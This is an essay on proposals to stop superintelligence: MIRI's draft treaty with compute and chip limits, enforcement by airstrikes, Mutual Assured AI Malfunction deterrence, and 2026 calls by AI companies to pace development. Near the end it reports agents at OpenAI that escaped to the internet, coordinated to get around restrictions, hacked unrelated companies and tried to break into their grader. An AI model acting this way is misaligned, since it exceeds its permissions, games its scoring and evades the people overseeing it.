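| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Households could still use chatbots and could run and adapt downloaded models. They would mainly notice that general-purpose chatbots had almost stopped improving.

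The rules would affect a university laboratory sooner. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's. The lab could train a model with 9 billion parameters on 185 billion tokens, which takes almost exactly 10²² FLOP, without asking permission. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so buying a third server would bring the lab under the rules. It might then have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

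An AI company could keep its chips and go on selling its existing models, but it could not train a new flagship model. With approval, it could train a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.85 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 used roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to need approval, but MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M1 used nearly four times the limit and would be illegal. Article IV does not specify whether several rounds of post-training on one model count together, so a company could propose a series of runs just below the limit, though inspectors could refuse them.

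### Why the drafters chose 10²⁴ FLOP

The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It describes the FLOP limits as a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods known when the agreement began, and that secret research would not later make 10²² FLOP enough.

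One reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might already be enough, which a single H100 at full speed could perform in about 27 hours. No government could police that, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on policing it. If the reader is right, the 16-chip rule would fail, and so would any treaty based on counting chips.

The drafters expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after they wrote it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run two years later would be equivalent to one about nine times larger at the time of drafting. If it falls 16-fold a year, the lower of MIRI's estimates for catching up with existing models, the run would be equivalent to one 256 times larger. The same limit could therefore allow much more capable models than the drafters had in mind, and the technical body would probably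 have to lower it immediately.

The 16-chip limit is also a compromise. The book had suggested eight chips as clearly safe, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) still used that figure three months before the final draft. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16.

### Registering and moving the chips

Under Article V, countries would have 120 days to find all their covered clusters, register them and bring them into monitored sites. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they were connected. Countries would update it every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

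An appendix to the same draft sets a slower timetable. Countries would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the rest. Starting with the largest makes sense because a few sites hold most of the chips. But an undeclared cluster of 100 H100s would need 289 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could complete two forbidden runs between day 100 and the end of the second year.

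Consolidation wouldn't require governments to own the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move them. If the American government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. If inspectors couldn't determine what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Chip factories would also have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines. The rules are stricter for machines because a country that left the agreement could use them to make chips for years. The approval requirement would also let the United States keep blocking the sale of ASML's best machines to China, and Article VIII would restrict research that might help Chinese factories catch up. Chinese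 negotiators could object to this much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

### Limits on research

Article VIII would restrict research into much better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or help anyone do it abroad. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would remain legal, and some of it could exceed the training limits.

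Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them. A single discovery could also bring several years of progress at once, with little warning. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Governments would interview such people, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

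The drafters narrowed these rules from the book's version, which restricted all research into AI methods beyond machine learning and let inspectors track researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. Even the narrower restriction on research would be hard to apply, because researchers often can't tell what a discovery will be good for. The inventors of the Transformer designed it mainly for machine translation, which would have looked like a permitted use.

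The legal precedent is uncertain too. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled on whether the law violated freedom of speech. Scher considers that question still open, and he calls checking compliance with a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

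### The nuclear originals

The drafters took much of their text from existing arms treaties. They use these precedents to show that governments can agree to such rules, not that the rules would work for AI.

| Clause in the draft | Nuclear original | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | NPT, 1968 | Five countries kept the bomb, but nobody could have superintelligence |
| Cap on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons | Physicists knew what a kiloton does, but nobody knows how many FLOP are dangerous |
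| Register of clusters | START I, 1991, under which both sides exchanged weapon locations | Companies own most of the chips |
| Monitoring of chip use | IAEA safeguards, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals | A chip can change tasks in seconds |
| Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | The original is one country's law, while the draft would apply to all members |
| Withdrawal | NPT, on three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the country gives up its large clusters |

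The cap is lower than the levels companies have already reached, and the drafters point out that START I also set limits below existing levels. That treaty required each side to withdraw more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. The AI agreement would be less demanding in this respect, because it would leave every existing model in use.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that nonproliferation is the wrong comparison for a ban that applies to every country. It instead compares the ban to wartime alliances between rivals. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Hitler together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. But in those cases the enemy had already invaded, and *The Coalition* concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and less external.

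### Countries that stay out or leave

A country outside the agreement could keep developing AI and overtake the members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others did, they might have a couple of years before another country caught up.

MIRI's reply relies mainly on chip controls. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved work, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest, and the coalition would pay for safer jobs at home.

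This could plausibly slow a country that has few chips. But Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around 4 million H100s, was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. A thousand H100s could complete a forbidden run in a month, so the coalition would have to win over every country with a substantial stock before chip controls could have much effect.

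The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb after it left the NPT. The world has survived four countries acquiring nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but by the drafters' reasoning it might not survive one superintelligence, so the agreement would have to work much better than the NPT has.

That is why the draft makes withdrawal difficult. During the twelve months' notice, a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to race ahead would have little reason to comply. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but they left these out. The draft relies instead on the threat of sanctions and, as a last resort, military action.

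### The power it gives to governments

Governments would know where nearly all large groups of AI chips were, who worked on AI and which methods they used. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting officials' powers by law, making their work more transparent and having several countries oversee it.

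The comparison holds only for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. For anyone who doubts that, the agreement would add to state power without removing a greater danger. Oversight by several countries is also limited, since only two governments have a veto and one of them is a one-party state. A French company wanting to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese official, and both could examine its training data.

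The draft includes some protections. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, and a country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum in other member countries. But the book's agency would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the November draft requires the technical body to share it with the US and Chinese governments. Sharing it would make it easier for the two governments to detect cheating, but would reduce everyone else's privacy.

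### The benefits people would give up

The drafters acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, harm the industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. A halt in November 2025 would probably have prevented the general-purpose models behind OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026. Later models might also have helped find medicines. The exemption for specialised systems would preserve only some of that benefit.

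Scher compares the agreement to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He puts the market for those chemicals at about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Nvidia's annual sales, a fairer comparison, were $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, 13 times the chemical market. Manufacturers could also switch to other chemicals that did the same job, but there is no substitute yet for a more capable general-purpose AI model.

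A shorter pause would have smaller downsides. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence. Some AI companies hope that AI systems could do much of that research for them. The drafters reply that early systems might be too weak to do it and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

Others would let training continue until models were clearly dangerous. That would preserve more of the benefits, but governments would then have to control how people used finished models as well as how developers trained new ones. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably tell when that point is near. Their case for stopping early is strong if the chance of extinction is near the 10% they cite, and much weaker if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%.

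### Political will and public support

Scher and colleagues admit in their paper's summary that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they repeat this in the version published in July 2026. They therefore describe a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals, and would begin tracking their own chips. They would then give each other confidential reports on their most important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits and jointly test inspection methods.

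The drafters offer this route as a possibility, not a recommendation, and it conflicts with their warning that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce. The annotations to the book's treaty advise against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control. But the two governments seem unlikely to exchange inspectors before they have shared much information.

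Scher sees one advantage the agreement has over nuclear disarmament. A bomb gives its owner power over others, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers too, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. The argument depends on governments sharing MIRI's view of the danger. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat, and the agreement would strengthen that reason by holding its rivals back.

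A much larger group has supported the general idea of a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ..." and strong public support for going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it within weeks, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, also signed.

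That range of support shows that a ban can appeal to people who agree on little else, but the signatories did not endorse any particular way of enforcing one. The statement sets no compute limit and doesn't mention chips, inspectors or research. Its second condition goes further than the MIRI draft, which would let the American and Chinese governments lift the restrictions without asking the public.

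The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called for a treaty in June 2026. American legislators had made little progress by then. Senator Bernie Sanders told a public forum that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat" (quoted in MIRI's *Announcing*, 2026). MIRI has also compiled official Chinese statements, going back to 2017, that express willingness to work with other countries on AI governance. Agreeing to talks is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, which the draft would require.

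## Using force against a country that breaks the limits

Sanctions might not stop a government that expected superintelligence to make it far more powerful than its rivals. Some proposals would therefore let other countries disable the offender's computers by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by missile.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal

In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In later notes, he ruled out using nuclear weapons first, but he wanted those countries to strike even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation.

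Yudkowsky wanted the coalition to announce this policy well in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believed that a Russian cluster might kill everyone, and Russia threatened to answer any attack on the cluster with nuclear weapons. The three might bomb it anyway, since they would expect to die otherwise. If Russia assumed they were bluffing, it would keep building, and both sides would end up at war by mistake. Yudkowsky blamed this kind of unclear warning for both world wars.

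Critics replied that threatening a nuclear power in this way is brinkmanship and would probably fail. One of them imagined China giving the United States six months to shut down its AI companies or face airstrikes. The American government would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more demands, so it might hide its data centres and speed up its research. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller. The critics added that a world alarmed enough to risk nuclear war could first spend far more on safety research and cut the offender off from chips and the internet.

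Yudkowsky's coalition would be in a better position than China in this example, because its members would have stopped their own large training runs, so a country that gave in would not be handing the lead to a rival. The country would still have to believe that the members had stopped, and that belief would depend on inspections it had refused to join.

### What the draft treaty would permit

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 agreement kept the option of force, under the name "Protective Actions". Members would first try to settle disputes. They would also help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement. The earlier treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website sets out detailed rules.

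Under those rules, any member could act if it had credible evidence that a country or group was breaking the limits to develop superintelligence, or was about to. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate.

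The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The agency's council would review the attack afterwards and could call for sanctions if the attack had been unjustified.

These rules still leave much to the attacker's judgement. Under the text, any unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. Models of ordinary ability exceed those limits, so training one could meet the first condition for an attack.

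The emergency exception could also become the usual route. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 times the limit. The promise not to retaliate would not bind a country that had never joined, which is the case Yudkowsky was writing about.

### The law and the Osirak strike

The treaty text bases the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a country's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a country may also strike first when an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over a raid in 1837, and requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run is not an armed attack, and its developer may not intend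 to harm anyone. Bombing it would be preventive force, meaning force against a danger that may arise later. Most international lawyers consider preventive force illegal without the Security Council's approval.

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members could veto approval for the use of force. A new treaty would not solve the problem, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other agreements. Countries that joined the treaty might be able to consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, but they could not consent on behalf of a country that stayed out.

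Yudkowsky's precedent was Israel's attack on Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs. Twelve days later, in Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Even the United States voted in favour, though the council imposed no sanctions.

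Yudkowsky argued that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but Iraq responded to the strike by putting more effort into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors found a decade later. A government whose data centre had been bombed could also continue AI development in secret, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

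Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other precedents for sabotage, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons either, so these precedents are weak evidence of how the United States, China or Russia would respond to an attack on its data centres.

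### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, described how the threat of force might restrain AI development without a treaty. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Their reasoning is that a country in sole control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. If the country lost control of the superintelligence, it could destroy the rivals too. In both cases the rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

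The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. Governments would start with espionage, then covertly interfere with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks. If the project continued, they could bomb data centres and power plants, and eventually targets unrelated to AI. The main trigger the three propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human help.

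This works only if each government can follow the other's progress and recognise when to act, the data centres remain vulnerable, and the threat is believable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want companies to build data centres far from cities, and they want governments not to fortify them. They also want the two sides to discuss their limits in advance and, later, to accept inspections.

Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, MAIM would allow AI development to continue below the trigger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM also has an advantage over an open race, because mutual sabotage slows both sides down. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates two claims that critics often confuse: that countries will sabotage one another whatever anyone recommends, and that governments should try to make this arrangement stable.

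### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table applies them to nuclear attack and to a bid for superintelligence.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The act requires crossing a clear line | Yes, an attack is a distinct event | Doubtful, because AI takes over research gradually |
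| Rivals can see it happen | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Spies would have to follow work inside companies |
| Rivals can explain the line in advance | Fairly easy | Hard, since people disagree about what counts as automated research |
| Rivals are able to respond | Submarines can survive a first strike | Sabotage may only cause delay |
| Rivals are willing to respond | They have already suffered an attack | They would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence |
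| The cost exceeds the gain | The attacker could lose its cities | The developer could lose months, but might gain world dominance |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Usually | Usually, but fear of losing the race could encourage gambling |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why fear of disaster restrains a nuclear attacker more than an AI developer. A nuclear first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds:

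(upfront cost + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

Success here means destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 units to retaliation if the attack fails. With a 50% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than 102 units. With a 10% chance, winning has to be worth more than 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking very unattractive.

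Under the model's assumptions, the loser of an AI race cannot retaliate once the winner has superintelligence. Waiting also doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, because a country's rival may cause one anyway. MAIM is meant to add the missing penalty for racing and to impose it before anyone wins.

Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND research institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first. He objects that MAIM would reverse this by keeping both sides constantly ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM never relied on retaliation, and compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is worrying for a policy meant to prevent war, since the United States and Israel were fighting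 Iran by March 2026.

### Whether governments could see the trigger

MAIM would initially rely on spies rather than the inspectors proposed in the treaty plans. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling AI chips for a national cloud service. American officials might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. They could also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though they were watching Chinese AI closely.

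Each government would also know that the other might misread the evidence. A government that expected an attack could strike first, and the other could reason the same way. A very rapid breakthrough would leave even less time to check the evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no country has taken the grid down.

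That example is less reassuring when applied to AI. Taking down a power grid is an obvious attack, whereas companies already automate a little more of their research each month. A government could always argue that the latest step was too small to justify a war.

MIRI also finds the plan circular, because governments would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they could not tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests acting earlier, such as when advanced chips are produced or gathered in large data centres. Violations would then be easier to detect, but governments would have to justify attacking chips that might never have produced anything dangerous.

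### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so corrupting a training run may set it back only to the last good copy. Destroying hardware by cyberattack is also difficult. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but progress continued, though more slowly.

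Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the industry more fragile than Mazarr does, because its largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and an attack on the chip supply chain could block replacements for months or years.

The first real evidence came from the 2026 Iran war, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Kahn (2026) reported that the strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates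 and disrupted banking and payments.

In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). By mid-September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE data zones, and customers had to move their work to other regions, according to a company announcement (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

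Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026), so the aim was not to stop AI development. The attacks still show that drones can disable a large data centre and cut off services to ordinary people. They also support the view that attacking a few sites mainly causes delay, since customers could use computers elsewhere, as could an AI company with several clusters.

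Governments could make delay even more likely by protecting their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals gain little from trying. Mazarr likewise recommends dispersing, hiding and fortifying AI sites.

MAIM requires the opposite, that AI companies stay open to foreign hackers. This also makes their models easier to steal, so a government would have to choose between following MAIM and preventing the spread of dangerous AI. But strong protection against hackers is also risky. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left.

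### The danger of nuclear war

Delaney made a rough estimate of whether MAIM would work, using the case of China trying to stop an American project. Delaney put the chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If so, there was a 60% chance that China would delay the project by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, there was a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

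0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The same figures imply a 17% chance that China would carry out the sabotage and the United States would refuse to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That would not necessarily mean nuclear war, but Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes assassinating researchers, bombing data centres and, finally, setting off nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. MAIM could therefore lead to the first use of nuclear weapons that Yudkowsky ruled out.

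Under the 2023 argument, bombing a data centre at a 5% risk of a full US-Russian nuclear war would be justified only if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least about three percentage points. A strike that delayed one project by six months would be unlikely to do that unless governments used the time to agree on lasting limits.

The case for running such a risk also depends on whether one country could gain a decisive lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned this because American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment that would justify an attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. If Mazarr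 is right, a country that attacked would risk war to prevent an advantage it could have matched later.

### False evidence and damage to the cause

A government could use a supposed AI threat as an excuse for a war it wanted for other reasons. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq by claiming it had weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found. The draft treaty forbids such pretexts, but its council would review an attack only after it had begun. Critics of Yudkowsky's plan also suggested that an AI system trying to harm people could invent evidence of a hidden cluster and provoke a nuclear war.

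Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears thought his article had damaged their cause by making concern about AI sound fanatical. Others pointed out that countries usually enforce treaties by withdrawing cooperation or imposing sanctions, not by threatening armed force. Yudkowsky answered that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that honest advocates should admit the harm enforcement could cause. He distinguished enforcement by states from private violence, which he rejected.

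His openness makes the plan easier to judge but probably also makes a coalition harder to build, since the statements on AI risk that attracted the widest support did not include enforcement.

### Shared off-switches before missiles

A 2026 proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would add several steps between sanctions and missile strikes. A new international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing in a few remote, closely monitored sites. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off that member's access first to the best models and then to computing power.

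If that failed, member states could vote to shut down the computers remotely. The suggested threshold is about 30% of members, so 15 countries in a group of 50 could act even if the organisation and the great powers objected. As a last resort, any country with the means could attack a site on its own. The sites' remote locations would limit civilian deaths.

Unlike a missile, an off-switch kills nobody directly, and governments can reverse a mistaken shutdown. A low voting threshold for using it would also stop a few powerful countries from protecting a dangerous project. But it would let a minority interrupt everyone's AI services, or threaten to do so to win unrelated concessions. The switch would also be an obvious target for hackers.

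Under the proposal, France, Britain and other European countries would start the process, partly because France and Britain have nuclear weapons and Europe is on better terms with the United States and China than those two are with each other. The European countries would warn in advance that they might respond to uncontrolled AI development with economic pressure, cyberattacks and eventually conventional missiles. The author even considers a strike on American data centres, but admits being unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. An American president would have good reason to doubt that France would bomb an ally, so the threat might not persuade anyone.

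Remote shutdown would also need secure hardware that engineers have not yet built, so it would not work on the millions of chips that already exist. A country planning to break the rules would try to keep some of those chips. Other countries would still have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and an attack against it.

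## AI companies and US legislators call for limits in 2026

Until 2026, most of the people asking for strict limits on AI were campaigners and independent researchers. That year, senior staff at the leading AI companies and some members of Congress joined them. Some wanted development to slow immediately, while others wanted governments to build the means of slowing it later, a request that a company can support without delaying its next model.

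### Anthropic's June report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes how much of its own research the company had handed to its model Claude. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code in Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to speed it up. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

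Claude was not as good at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a better step. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* thought the growth in AI-written code showed little more than that AI is a helpful tool. Better evidence that AI can speed up AI development came in November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

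Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It expected to slow or pause its own work only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left those questions open and promised to work on them.

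Anthropic said limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear arms, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". That is true of a forbidden run inside a declared data centre, but less true of a new site with 100,000 chips, which satellites can find. Anthropic cited the 1987 missile treaty as proof that rivals can build a system of checks, but added that such systems took decades to develop and that there would not be that much time for AI.

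The same month, OpenAI called for an international body, an idea its leaders had put forward in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more immediate measures in a separate June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted compulsory testing of AI models, as with aircraft, and a power to block unsafe releases.

The US government was already intervening in other ways. Also in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not specify the danger.

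### Agents that broke into other companies

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own by running programs and using other software. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

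The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. They also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their performance. One message read "We should obey collective". Models learn to write from human text, including fiction, so the line is poor evidence of why the agents acted this way, but the break-ins are serious whatever the explanation.

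Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had also broken into other companies' systems. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

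The incidents are better evidence for putting monitors inside companies than for controlling compute. A cap on training doesn't restrict models that are already in use, as these agents were, and a register of chips would have shown only that OpenAI's chips were in their expected locations. OpenAI itself needed almost two weeks to find out what its agents were doing, so an inspector measuring power use would have had little chance of detecting it.

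### The employees' request

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

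The request contains no compute limit or date, and no signatory asked for a slowdown that summer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as a means of slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The verification researchers had been asking for roughly the same thing since 2023, but this request had far more influential supporters.

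SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped write OpenAI's 2023 proposal and now ran a rival company. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

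OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the statement a week later and cited the break-ins as a reason for compulsory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)). To act on the request, the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress, and prepare ways of verifying them.

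### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei went further than the employees on 12 September, when he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he cited the faster progress since the summer, as AI took over more AI research, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

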